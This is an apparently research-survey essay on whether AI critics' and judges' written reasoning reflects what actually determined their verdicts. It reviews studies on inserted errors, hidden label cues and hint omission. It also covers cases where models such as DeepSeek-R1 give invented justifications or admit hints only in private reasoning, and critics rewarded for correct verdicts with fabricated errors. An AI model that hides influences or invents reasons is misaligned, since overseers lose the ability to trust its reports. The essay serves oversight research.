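The results are less clear for cases where errors didn't spread. The researchers had an AI judge decide whether the model silently bypassed the altered step or explicitly corrected it. On the easy maths, the judge classified 94.5% of continuations as bypasses and 1.6% as corrections. But when the researchers changed the judge's instructions, the share of bypasses among continuations without a spreading error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The count of spreading errors is much more reliable, because two human annotators agreed on every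 case they labelled. The distinction would matter a great deal for a critic, since a critic that corrects an error has performed a check, while one that bypasses it may not have.

When the work is hard for the critic, its written checks are more likely to determine its verdict. This makes the critique more informative to an overseer, but it also makes the critic more likely to reach a wrong verdict because of a mistake in those checks.

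Conflicting evidence, like difficulty, can make a model's answer depend more on individual steps in its written reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from models' reasoning about short reviews. When a review had a single cue, removing a sentence changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time. When cues conflicted, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, removing a sentence changed its answer 35% of the time. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate rose from 8% to 28%. A critic weighing a report's merits against its faults may therefore depend more on individual checks than one looking at an obvious error, though the study did not test critiques of reports.

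### Training

The main part of the same study covers 16 models that developers released in 2025 and early 2026. Basu and Chakraborty call the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer "necessity", and it varied enormously:

| Model | Judging sentiment | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |
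| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

Basu and Chakraborty attribute the high figures to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, rather than to merely producing reasoning text. Training may well matter, because difficulty can't easily explain why o4-mini needed nearly every sentence to judge a review, but their case for this particular kind of training is weaker. They classed the reasoning mode of Grok-4, one of their main counterexamples, as lacking it because of how the model behaved. But its developer, xAI, said at the July 2025 launch that it had used reinforcement learning on a very large scale to refine the model's reasoning, so Grok-4's low figures count against their explanation. Nemotron-Ultra, which they also class as lacking this training, had a necessity of 88.7% on maths, where it got only 43% of the answers right. Small models averaged 55% there,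 and both results could reflect the difficulty of the task.

Text with low necessity can still be useful. Kimi-K2.5 got 96% of the maths problems right with written reasoning and 2% without it, yet removing any single sentence rarely changed its answer.

Basu and Chakraborty consider whether necessity might be low because steps back one another up. They reason that if a model has *k* independent routes to an answer, at most 1/*k* of its steps can be necessary, and conclude that GPT-5.4's 0.1% necessity on sentiment would require at least 1,000 routes. But their inequality implies at most 1,000 routes, and two are enough to bring necessity to zero. The recalculating pens critique already has two, subtracting and adding back. The low figures could therefore reflect redundant steps, decorative steps, or checks that confirmed a correct answer.

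Inserting errors and removing sentences lead to different findings about reasoning training. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, errors spread less in a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 than in Gemma on two of the three problem sets: 2.7% versus 22.3% on general knowledge, and 16.8% versus 40.9% on hard reasoning. On school maths, the rates were similar, at 5.1% and 3.9%. The two findings don't contradict each other, because a model can depend on the content of a step and still be good at catching a wrong one. A critic's resistance to an inserted error therefore isn't evidence that its checks are decorative.

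### Where the influence lies in a long text

If influence faded towards the end of a model's reasoning, the last part of a long critique would deserve less credit. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report such a fade in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were matching brackets, logic puzzles and school maths, with 100 problems each. The researchers altered one step, removed all later steps, and measured how far the correct answer's lead over the best alternative shrank. If the lead is *m* with clean reasoning and *m′* with the altered step, the loss is

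100 × (*m* − *m′*) / |*m*|

They call the step with the largest average loss the reasoning horizon. According to their summary, it lies 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning, and later steps contribute little or even do harm. But in their detailed results for the logic puzzles, the horizon ranged from about 70% to 100%. For two of the three models, it was the sixteenth and last step, so there were no later steps.

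The horizon also marks a peak, so the most influential step in these experiments came late. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a small loss at a given step could mean the earlier steps had already been enough. They used only problems the models had answered correctly, so the confirmation objection applies fully to the steps after the peak.

In one case, the written reasoning seemed to hinder the model. Gemma got 99% of the logic puzzles right, but altering its reasoning increased the correct answer's lead by 52.5% on average.

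Other studies differ on whether earlier or later steps have more influence. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, later steps had more influence on average. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, errors a quarter of the way through the reasoning spread 33.5% of the time, compared with 27.4% at the halfway point and 22.5% at three-quarters. The methods probably explain much of the difference. Forcing an answer straight after a step makes late steps look more influential, because they often contain the result, while letting the model write on gives early errors more text to affect.

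An overseer still can't tell from this where to stop reading. A critique usually follows the order of the work, so its decisive check comes wherever the error is. In the pens solution the error is in the second line, but if the error had been in the division, the decisive check would have come last.

A small experiment by Basu and Chakraborty bears more directly on length. They asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain, for each step of its reasoning about 100 reviews, why the step was necessary and what would change without it. The average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, while necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. They conclude that a prompt can't create faithfulness.

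The number of necessary steps increased, which the percentages don't show. Multiplying each share by the average length gives about 1.7 necessary steps in the ordinary reasoning and 2.7 in the longer version, while the unnecessary steps went from about 10.6 to 14.9. This is rough arithmetic on averages, but it suggests that the longer version had about one more necessary step and four more unnecessary ones. Extra checks probably add mostly words on easy work, but more of them could be necessary on work that the critic finds hard.

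### Tests on critics

Some researchers have tested critics by having them write their reasoning again. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) examines a moderation model that reasons about a text before labeling it harmful or safe. Taking a majority vote over newly sampled reasoning changed the label for only 5.08% of inputs. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), five new samples changed 2.5% of a similar model's verdicts on text, and the length of the model's reasoning had almost no correlation with whether its verdict was right (−0.03).

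Both papers take this as a sign that the reasoning comes after the verdict. That may be so, but a critic whose verdict depended entirely on the subtraction would also reject the pens solution every time if it always subtracted correctly. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* gives a better reason for suspicion, which is how developers train these models. They first give the model examples of reasoning that people or other models wrote to support the correct label, then reward reasoning that ends in that label. This may teach the model to defend its first impression rather than test it.

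Other experiments remove the critic's reasoning altogether. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tests judges told to give a verdict with no explanation. Most become less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, Qwen3-30B's consistency measures get 52% worse, while a few of the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, hold steady or improve slightly. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compares small judges with and without reasoning and finds that reasoning has less room to improve the larger ones. Both results resemble the pattern in solvers, where the model depends more on the text when the task is hard for it.

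*Cherry-pick Override* reports the most revealing test on an ordinary critic. Judges had to decide whether a set of evidence supported a claim, refuted it or conflicted, and they tended to pick a side even when the evidence conflicted. To see whether written checks would change this, the researchers had each judge list the evidence for and against the claim in one session, then gave it that list in a second session before it decided. Most of the one-sided verdicts remained, even though the judges had written down the counter-evidence themselves. In one sample, the procedure removed 17 one-sided verdicts but added 11 wrong verdicts of "conflicting".

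Devasier found the opposite in a masked diffusion model, whose fact-checking accuracy fell sharply when it was given flawed justifications. None of these experiments changed one check in a critique and left the rest alone, which would show whether the verdict depends on that check.

An overseer can sometimes tell from the output format alone that the written checks didn't change the verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which catalogues failures in working evaluation systems, describes judges that must give the score before the reasons. A model that writes from left to right can't base its score on checks it writes afterward, unless it reasoned through them privately first.

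## Does a critique mention everything that influenced its verdict?

A critique can describe checks that affected its verdict but leave out other influences. Suppose the pens solution is labeled "written by an expert". The critic gets 253 where the solution has 263, decides that an expert probably had a reason for the difference, and writes "The working is sound. Accept." The critique doesn't mention the label, so the overseer has no way of knowing that it determined the verdict.

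Researchers test whether a critique omits something that influenced its verdict by changing an irrelevant detail, called a cue, while keeping the work being judged the same. If the critic's output has no randomness and its verdict changes, the cue caused the change. The researchers can then check whether the critique mentions the cue.

### Changing a label

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran this experiment on six AI judges, all now old. Each judge chose the better of two texts and gave a brief reason. It judged 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language answers to factual questions, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. A sentence after the texts labelled each one, for example as written in 2025 or in 1950. Other labels gave the source (human, expert, language model or unknown) or the author's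 education, age, gender or ethnicity. The judge then saw the same pair with the labels swapped.

For the date labels, the size of the effect is

shift = share choosing text 1 when it has the "2025" label − share choosing text 1 when it has the "1950" label

If a judge picks the first text in 65 of 100 pairs under one labelling and 35 under the other, the shift is 30 percentage points. At least 30 verdicts must have changed, and possibly more, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. Marioriyad and colleagues also counted how many of the explanations mentioned the label. These are the results for stories, where positive shifts favour newer texts and educated authors:

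| Judge | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Education: shift | Education: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

The results are clearest where no explanation mentioned the label. The date labels changed at least 71 of Claude 3 Haiku's 100 verdicts, and none of its 200 explanations mentioned the date. The other figures are harder to interpret because they cover all explanations, including those for verdicts that the label didn't change. Qwen3 mentioned education in 26 of its 200 explanations (13%). Even if all 26 came from the 74 or more pairs where its verdict changed, at least 122 explanations for those pairs didn't mention education.

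Source labels had smaller effects, and the judges almost never mentioned them. When GPT-4o compared factual answers, an "expert" label shifted its verdicts by 18 points relative to an "unknown" one, and no explanation mentioned the label. Gender labels shifted verdicts inconsistently, by between −6 and +4 points. *The Silent Judge* by Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani, an earlier two-judge version of the study, also found that judges preferred newer texts and expert sources and almost never mentioned the labels.

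Some judges mentioned the labels more often when explaining their verdicts on factual answers. Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of these explanations and Qwen3 in 57%, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Mentioning a label also doesn't prove that it influenced the verdict. Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations for factual answers, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points.

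An overseer would need to know that the judge had relied on one of these labels, even if the label could be reasonable evidence. An answer from 1950 may be out of date, and a judge that can't verify a claim has some reason to trust an expert, but the labels in this experiment were invented. The instruction to be brief is a bigger limitation for the question of length. A judge limited to two sentences may leave out a minor influence for lack of space, and the study didn't test whether longer explanations would have included it.

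### When the explanation changes and the verdict doesn't

Tapwal and colleagues also compared explanations in cases where the verdict stayed the same. Their judges were five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Zephyr families. In most tests, a single language model wrote the summaries as paraphrases, so neither summary in a pair should have been much better than the other. Two people each compared 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

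Each judge worked under five conditions:

- **Blind:** the summaries had no labels.
- **Truth:** labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older program that extracts sentences from the document.
- **Flip:** the same labels, swapped.
- **Placebo:** a credible-looking badge that carried no information.
- **Reveal-After:** the judge saw the swapped labels, gave a verdict, then saw the original labels and could revise it.

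For the paraphrased pairs, even the "Truth" labels were partly false, since a language model had written both summaries.

When the researchers asked for a direct verdict with a short explanation, labels had a large effect. Without labels, Gemma preferred the first summary in 540 of 1,000 comparisons. It preferred that summary all 1,000 times when a label attributed it to a language model, and 960 times with the placebo badge.

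Swapping the labels gave conflicting results. If the judges simply preferred the language-model label, the swap should have moved their verdicts to the other summary. In the raw counts, Gemma still chose the first summary 800 times, but a separate breakdown shows movement towards the second. It is therefore unclear how much of the effect came from what the labels said and how much from adding labels at all.

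To compare explanations, Tapwal and colleagues turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. They measured the distance between the labelled and unlabelled explanations as

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

where cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. Among cases with the same verdict, the average distance was between about 0.75 and 0.81. They concluded that the judges had substantially rewritten their explanations.

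That conclusion is plausible, but the figures are suspicious. A distance of 0.75 implies a cosine similarity of −0.5, meaning the two explanations pointed in largely opposite directions. Explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should be much closer, so the formula or the reported values are probably wrong. The researchers also didn't measure how much an explanation changes after a harmless edit to the prompt, which could alter the wording too.

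A second measure was whether the explanation's wording was closer to a description of the favoured label or of the other one. Mistral's explanations matched the favoured label about 43% of the time, Llama's 25% to 35%, and the other models' at most about 10%. Random matching would give 50%, so these scores don't show that explanations adopted the label's language. Determining whether they did would require comparing these scores with those of unlabelled explanations.

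### Structured reasoning and padding

Tapwal and colleagues tested whether a judge resists irrelevant cues better when it has to consider several criteria. They used a structured prompt that told the judge to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, then padded one summary with redundant text.

The padding moved direct verdicts towards the longer summary by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model, and structured verdicts by 9 to 14 points. With the structured prompt, the judges' explanations also echoed the padding more often, in 48% to 70% of cases compared with 30% to 55%. Rewriting a summary in a more assertive tone had a similar effect, moving direct verdicts by 4 to 11 points and structured ones by 8 to 14.

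When a critique uses a list of criteria, a cue can influence more of its judgements. A padded summary might look slightly more complete, and an assertive one slightly more accurate, without any single judgement being obviously wrong. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises a similar possibility for reasoning problems, where a hint could produce plainly illogical reasoning or could act as a subtle bias that accumulates mostly without being mentioned. If a label added 0.2 points to each of ten ratings, the total would rise by 2 points, and an overseer who inspected the ratings one at a time would probably not notice.

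However, the experiment is weaker evidence about longer critiques than it appears. Tapwal and colleagues say the structured judge writes notes and scores before its verdict, but in the prompt they print, the verdict comes first, followed by an explanation of two to four sentences, as in the direct prompt. If the judges followed that prompt, their structured critiques were no longer than the direct ones. The structured judges also called 71% to 84% of unlabelled pairs ties, while the direct judges never did, so more of the structured verdicts could shift towards the padded summary.

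### Recording evidence before scoring

The remedy Tapwal and colleagues propose is to make the judge commit to its evidence before it states a preference. They call the procedure Proof-Before-Preference, and it has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary under each criterion, quoting the passages that support them. It gives no score or verdict, and it can't edit the notes later.
2. Using only those notes, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
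3. The scores are added up to give a ranking, and the judge justifies it in one sentence that refers to the notes.

For the pens problem, the critic would have to write down "288 − 35 = 253; the solution has 263" before giving a verdict. It could still accept the solution because an expert wrote it, but the recorded mismatch would make that harder to justify.

The procedure made the judges much more stable. These are the ranges across the five models:

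| | Direct verdict | Structured prompt | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties without labels | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Shift towards the summary labelled as a language model's | 29–49 points | 55–71 points | At most 1 point |
| Shift towards a padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Verdicts changed after the labels were corrected | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |

The ties make this success hard to interpret. The human comparison shows that calling most of these pairs ties was right, but a judge that called every pair a tie would also look perfectly resistant to labels and padding. To show that the procedure preserves good judgement, the researchers would need to run the same tests on pairs where one summary is clearly better.

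Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries, didn't measure the extra cost, and gave no confidence intervals, so some of the smaller differences could be noise. The judge also sees the labels while it writes its notes, so a label could affect which passages it quotes. The *Cherry-pick Override* experiment described earlier is another reason for caution, because judges there listed the evidence on both sides first and still mostly gave one-sided verdicts.

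### Longer reasoning and missing hints

The best-known evidence on length comes from models solving problems. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with hints at the answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was also longer, on average, than reasoning that mentioned it.

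This counts against the idea that longer texts are more complete. But it doesn't show that writing more makes a model omit more. Harder questions may cause both, since a model tends to write more on them and may also be more likely to follow a hint without saying so.

Suppose that a model writes 1,000 tokens on easy questions and mentions the hint 60% of the time, and that it writes 3,000 tokens on hard questions and mentions the hint 20% of the time. With 100 questions of each kind, the average lengths are

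hint mentioned: (60 × 1,000 + 20 × 3,000) / 80 = 1,500 tokens

hint omitted: (40 × 1,000 + 80 × 3,000) / 120 ≈ 2,333 tokens

Responses that omit the hint are over 50% longer than those that mention it, but length is unrelated to omission when easy and hard questions are considered separately.

Some evidence supports this explanation. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tested how well an AI monitor could tell from two small models' reasoning whether they had used a hint. The monitor did better on easier science questions than on harder ones, and its score fell as logic puzzles got larger. They suggest that a model can work out the answer to an easy question openly, but may use the hint on a hard one without clearly writing that down. Liu and colleagues found that when the model was less certain, its answers depended more on steps that didn't logically support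 them (correlations of 0.33 to 0.80).

When a problem is hard for them, models rely more on their written steps, but their reasoning may also be less likely to reveal an outside influence.

Allowing longer responses during training may make it harder to detect when a hint has influenced a model's answer. Xiong and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same maths problems with different limits on response length. They used a monitor to detect the influence of hints. Its score is the share of hint-influenced cases it catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. As the limit rose from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, the average score fell from 0.36 to 0.29, even though the model became slightly better at the tasks. The experiment used one small model and varied the limit in training rather than the length of a particular response.

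In a later and broader test, Young found no consistent relationship between length and how often models acknowledged hints. The test covered 12 open reasoning models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the hinted answer. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a median of 951 tokens and acknowledged the hint in 84.9% of influenced cases, while OLMo-3-7B wrote a median of 3,818 and acknowledged it in 56.9%. But Seed-1.6-Flash was also brief and acknowledged only 39.7%, and OLMo-3.1-32B wrote at length and acknowledged 81.0%. These models differ in much more than length, so a better test would sample long and short responses from one model to the same question, as Wang and Reid did when they studied accuracy.

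### How the classifier affects the rate

Young's acknowledgement rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the 39% from Anthropic's study. More explicit hints and a different version of the model may explain some of the gap, but the rate also depends heavily on how a study decides what counts as an acknowledgement.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A search for set phrases counted 74.4% of the reasoning texts as faithful. Adding a panel of AI judges for texts with no matching phrase raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the model had relied on the hint as a reason for its answer, classified 69.7% as faithful.

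The two methods disagreed most about hints that attributed the answer to a professor. The search with the panel counted 97.3% of those cases as faithful, while Sonnet counted 53.9%. In 883 cases only the search and panel found an acknowledgement, and in 2 cases only Sonnet did. The reasoning usually mentioned the professor, but Sonnet often judged that the reasoning didn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. The model rankings also differed, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the search and panel and seventh under Sonnet.

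A critique could similarly contain the sentence "An expert wrote this solution, but I checked it independently." This sentence mentions the expert label but denies that it influenced the verdict. If we counted mentions, we would record it as an admission, even though it would mislead an overseer if the label had decided the verdict. The counts of zero in the study by Marioriyad and colleagues are less vulnerable to this problem, because an explanation that never mentions a label can't present it as a reason.

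### What models admit only in private

Some models acknowledge a hint in their private reasoning and then leave it out of the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where the same 12 models had followed a misleading one:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
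| Private reasoning doesn't | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The share of cases in which a model acknowledged the hint only in its private reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-OSS-120B, which did well when Young judged its reasoning, didn't mention the hint in any of its 819 answers. A model's private reasoning can therefore be fairly open about an influence that is missing from the text people read.

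The length of the private reasoning made no practical difference. The median was 4,832 tokens when both texts mentioned the hint, 4,276 when only the reasoning did, and 4,348 when neither did. A critic given more time to think may admit more in private, but these results give little reason to expect those admissions to reach the overseer.

Many of the omissions were less deceptive than a reader might infer from the percentages. On one anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out that A was right, noted that the supposed answer key gave C, and decided to go along with the key. Its whole answer was "C", which omits the hint but gives no false reason.

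Other answers did give false reasons. DeepSeek-R1 received a question about diabetic patients with catheters, along with a hint pointing to option D. In its private reasoning, it found medical support for option B. In its answer, it defended D with an explanation about dilute urine that had not appeared in the reasoning. A critique is closer to this case than to the single-letter answer, because a critic has to give reasons for its verdict. A longer critique would have room for more false reasons.

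A word search can miss paraphrases, and it can also count chance matches, because some of the search terms, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", are common words. Chance matches are more likely in thousands of tokens of private reasoning than in a short answer, so the gap may be somewhat exaggerated. A length limit also cut off some answers, which Young estimates could have added at most about three percentage points. Still, these problems don't easily explain a difference as large as 55.4% against 0.5%, and the private reasoning that Young quotes discusses the hints openly.

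### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that written reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. It has to compress a huge calculation, they say, and it can omit a hint while accurately describing other steps the answer depended on.

To test this, they took reasoning that the usual hint test had labelled unfaithful and replaced it with an ellipsis. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% in one. In another test, they trained models to forget individual reasoning steps. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the texts they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when the model forgot it. So reasoning can omit a hint and still influence the answer.

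They also sampled each model's reasoning many times. They argue that if omission results only from compression, some of the samples should mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 samples from Gemma 3 4B mentioned it was close to 90%. For the other small models, it stayed below 50%. When the answer was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, taking more samples barely raised the chance of a mention.

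This supports their view less than it first appears to. If each sample has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if mentions were random, they would increase similarly for every kind of hint as samples are added. But the curve for metadata hints would also be almost flat if each sample had a much lower chance of mentioning them. An overseer normally reads one critique, so the single-sample rate is the relevant one.

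Their strongest evidence comes from the split between direct and indirect effects described earlier. In all of the small models, reasoning that never mentioned the professor still carried part of the professor's influence. The hint changed what the model wrote, and the changed text made the hinted answer more likely, so the reasoning helped produce the answer rather than just justifying it afterwards.

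Zaman and Srivastava also report that their automatic detector of hint mentions was poor. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real (precision), and it found only 31% of the real ones (recall). They repeated the ellipsis and forgetting tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

An omission doesn't make the rest of an explanation false, but an overseer needs to know about a major influence regardless of whether leaving it out makes the explanation unfaithful or only incomplete. Suppose the label "written by an expert" makes a critic check a proof less carefully. Every check in the critique may be real and may affect the verdict, but the overseer would still want to know that the same proof from a student would have received a harsher review.

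A longer critique is most likely to help when the influence acts through the written reasoning, because the overseer can then look for checks that seem too generous. It helps less when the influence affects the verdict directly. In the small models, the metadata hint mostly affected the verdict directly, while the black squares mostly acted through the reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a similar result from the MonitorBench benchmark, in which monitors had more trouble detecting a cue that mainly affected the final answer than a condition that shaped the reasoning before it.

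## How training can reward correct verdicts with wrong reasons

The argument that extra length mainly persuades starts from the premise that training does not directly reward a critic for carrying out checks. This is true of the simplest scoring rule, which rewards only a correct verdict. Several developers now reward the reasons as well, and their critics give better ones, but those reasons aren't necessarily what produced the verdict.

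### Paying for the verdict alone

DeepSeek first trained its critic for mathematical proofs with a simple reward of 1 − |*s′* − *s*|, where *s′* is the critic's score for a proof and *s* is the expert's. Shao and colleagues then pointed out that this rule has a serious flaw, because the critic can earn the full reward on a faulty proof by giving the right score and inventing problems to justify it.

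The pens solution, with 263 where it should have 253, shows how. Suppose that an expert scores it 0, and that four critics review it:

| Problems the critic reports | Its score | Reward for the verdict alone | Reward if the reasons count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 288 − 35 is 253, not 263 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 × 24 is 278, not 288 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both of the above | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |

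The second critic rejects the solution because of an error that isn't there, but under the simple rule it receives the same reward as the first critic.

A critic can invent problems without losing reward only when the work really is faulty. If the solution had given 253, the expert would have scored it 1, and a critic that invented a fatal error would have earned nothing. So verdict-only training discourages false rejections. But once the critic is confident that the work is wrong, this training gives it no incentive to describe the real problems, because inventing ten problems earns the same reward as inventing one.

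Vague criticism is also fairly safe. A critic that scores every proof 0.5 gets a reward of 1 when the expert agrees and 0.5 when the expert doesn't. A complaint that "several steps need more justification" fits almost any proof. Finding the actual errors would earn more reward, but a critic that can't find them has little to gain from being specific.

### A reviewer for the critic

To fix this, Shao and colleagues trained a second AI reviewer, which they call a meta-verifier. It reads the problem, the proof and the critique, and judges whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the critic's score. The training had four steps:

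1. The researchers trained a first critic with the verdict-only rule.
2. Mathematical experts graded the quality of that critic's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1.
3. The meta-verifier learned to list the faults in an analysis and predict the expert's grade, with more reward for closer predictions.
4. The critic went through further training with a new reward, the product

format × (1 − |*s′* − *s*|) × meta-verifier's grade

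where the format term is 1 if the critique follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. Because the terms multiply, a critic with the right score and worthless reasons earns nothing. The last column of the table assumes that the meta-verifier grades the first three critiques 1, 0 and 0.5.

The average grade for the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs were exactly as accurate as before. This could mean either that the verdicts never depended much on the listed problems, or that the critic had been finding the real errors all along and only stopped adding invented ones.

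The 0.96 also comes from the meta-verifier whose scores the critic was trained to raise, so some of the improvement could come from the critic learning what that grader accepts. Another round of grading by the experts would be better evidence.

Training with this reward should favour short critiques of badly flawed work. As Shao and colleagues describe it, the meta-verifier checks whether the reported problems are real and sufficient, not whether the critic found all of them. A critic that names one fatal error and stops can therefore receive the full reward, and each further claim only adds a chance of being wrong.

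The researchers used the same idea to make a model honest about its own proofs. When they asked it to write a proof and review it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even where the separate critic easily found errors. Their new reward was

0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-score × quality of the self-review

again provided that the format was right. A model that writes a worthless proof and accurately explains what is wrong with it earns 0.24. If it calls the same proof perfect, it earns nothing.

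Checking a reported problem is also easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues used this to do without human labels in the last two rounds of training. They generated many critiques of each new proof. If a critique reported problems, they counted it only if most meta-verifications confirmed them. They report that the resulting labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if the critic and the meta-verifier both miss the same kind of error, a proof with that error would get a label of 1.

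### Rejecting a proof for the wrong reason

Newer critics still correctly reject proofs for the wrong reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 888 AI-written proofs of problems ranging from undergraduate courses to doctoral qualifying exams. Experts checked each proof in full and separated fatal errors from those a small correction would fix. This distinction matters because a critic can reject a broken proof over its notation rather than its fatal error.

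The researchers scored each critic twice. The first score covers only whether it accepted or rejected the proof. For the second, an AI grader also compared the critic's reasons, and the place where it located the error, with the experts' analysis. The grader agreed with expert assessments 96.7% of the time. These are the results on faulty proofs for five of the eleven critics:

| Critic | Score for rejecting | Score for rejecting with sound reasons |
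|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7 | 32.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

The average drop across all eleven was 12.3 points. GPT-5.5 lost about a quarter of its score, so roughly a quarter of its correct rejections rested on reasons the experts wouldn't accept. This share is approximate because the grader uses four levels. Claude Opus 4.8 lost less than a tenth of its score, but it had accepted most of the faulty proofs.

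Scores on valid proofs hardly changed, presumably because a critic that accepts a valid proof has no error to misidentify. The wrong reasons appear almost entirely in rejections of faulty proofs, where a reward based only on the verdict doesn't penalize the critic for inventing an error.

Kong and colleagues also compared verdict-only training with training that rewards the reasons as well, starting from the same 35-billion-parameter model and testing on 94 proofs held back from training. Before training, the model rejected 51.6% of the faulty proofs. Verdict-only training raised this to 67.3%, and rewarding the reasons as well raised it to 72.1%. Both trained versions accepted about 66% of the valid proofs, down from 76.1% before training. Rewarding reasons gave slightly better verdicts than verdict-only training, whereas in DeepSeek's experiment better reasons had left the verdicts unchanged.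 But the difference between 67.3% and 72.1% is fewer than five of the 94 proofs, and later adding about 1,200 repaired, now correct proofs to the training data had a much larger effect on the model's combined score for valid and faulty proofs.

The graders in the two projects have different weaknesses. DeepSeek's meta-verifier must judge whether a reported problem is real without an expert analysis, so it might accept a false report that is fluently written. Kong and colleagues' grader can compare the critique with the experts' answer, which makes grading much easier, but it may penalize a critic for finding a real error the experts overlooked.

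### Spurious correctness

What counts as a wrong reason is less obvious outside mathematics. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that compare two answers, explain their preference and supply the reward for training other models. In their example, someone writes that a presentation went terribly. Response A is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, while Response B explains the amygdala's role in public speaking anxiety and recommends more practice. The judge correctly prefers A, but its stated reason is that the bulleted list is easier to scan.

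Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness, and measure it as

spurious correctness = correct verdicts with reasons that don't match the reference / all correct verdicts

The reference is a written explanation of why one answer is better than the other. An AI grader picks out the decisive points in the reference and checks whether the judge's explanation includes them.

They then trained Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, in two ways. One version earned a reward of 1 for any correct verdict. The other earned 1 only if the verdict was correct and the reasons matched the reference. On HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons with labels and written reasons from human annotators, the results were:

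| Version of Qwen3-14B | Correct verdicts | Spurious correctness | Correct verdict and matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Rewarded for verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% |
| Rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% |

For every 1,000 comparisons, verdict-only training produced 14 more correct verdicts but 44 fewer cases in which the judge got both the verdict and the reasons right. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen an improvement. The 14B model's spurious correctness also rose on two other benchmarks, from 20.1% to 29.0% on one and from 36.9% to 45.7% on the other.

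This did not happen with the smaller Qwen3-8B. After verdict-only training, its spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 was 44.6%, slightly down from 45.8%, and it rose by only one or two points on the other two benchmarks. Rewarding reasons lowered it to 34.6% on HelpSteer3. So verdict-only training doesn't always damage a judge's reasons, but it didn't improve them much in either model.

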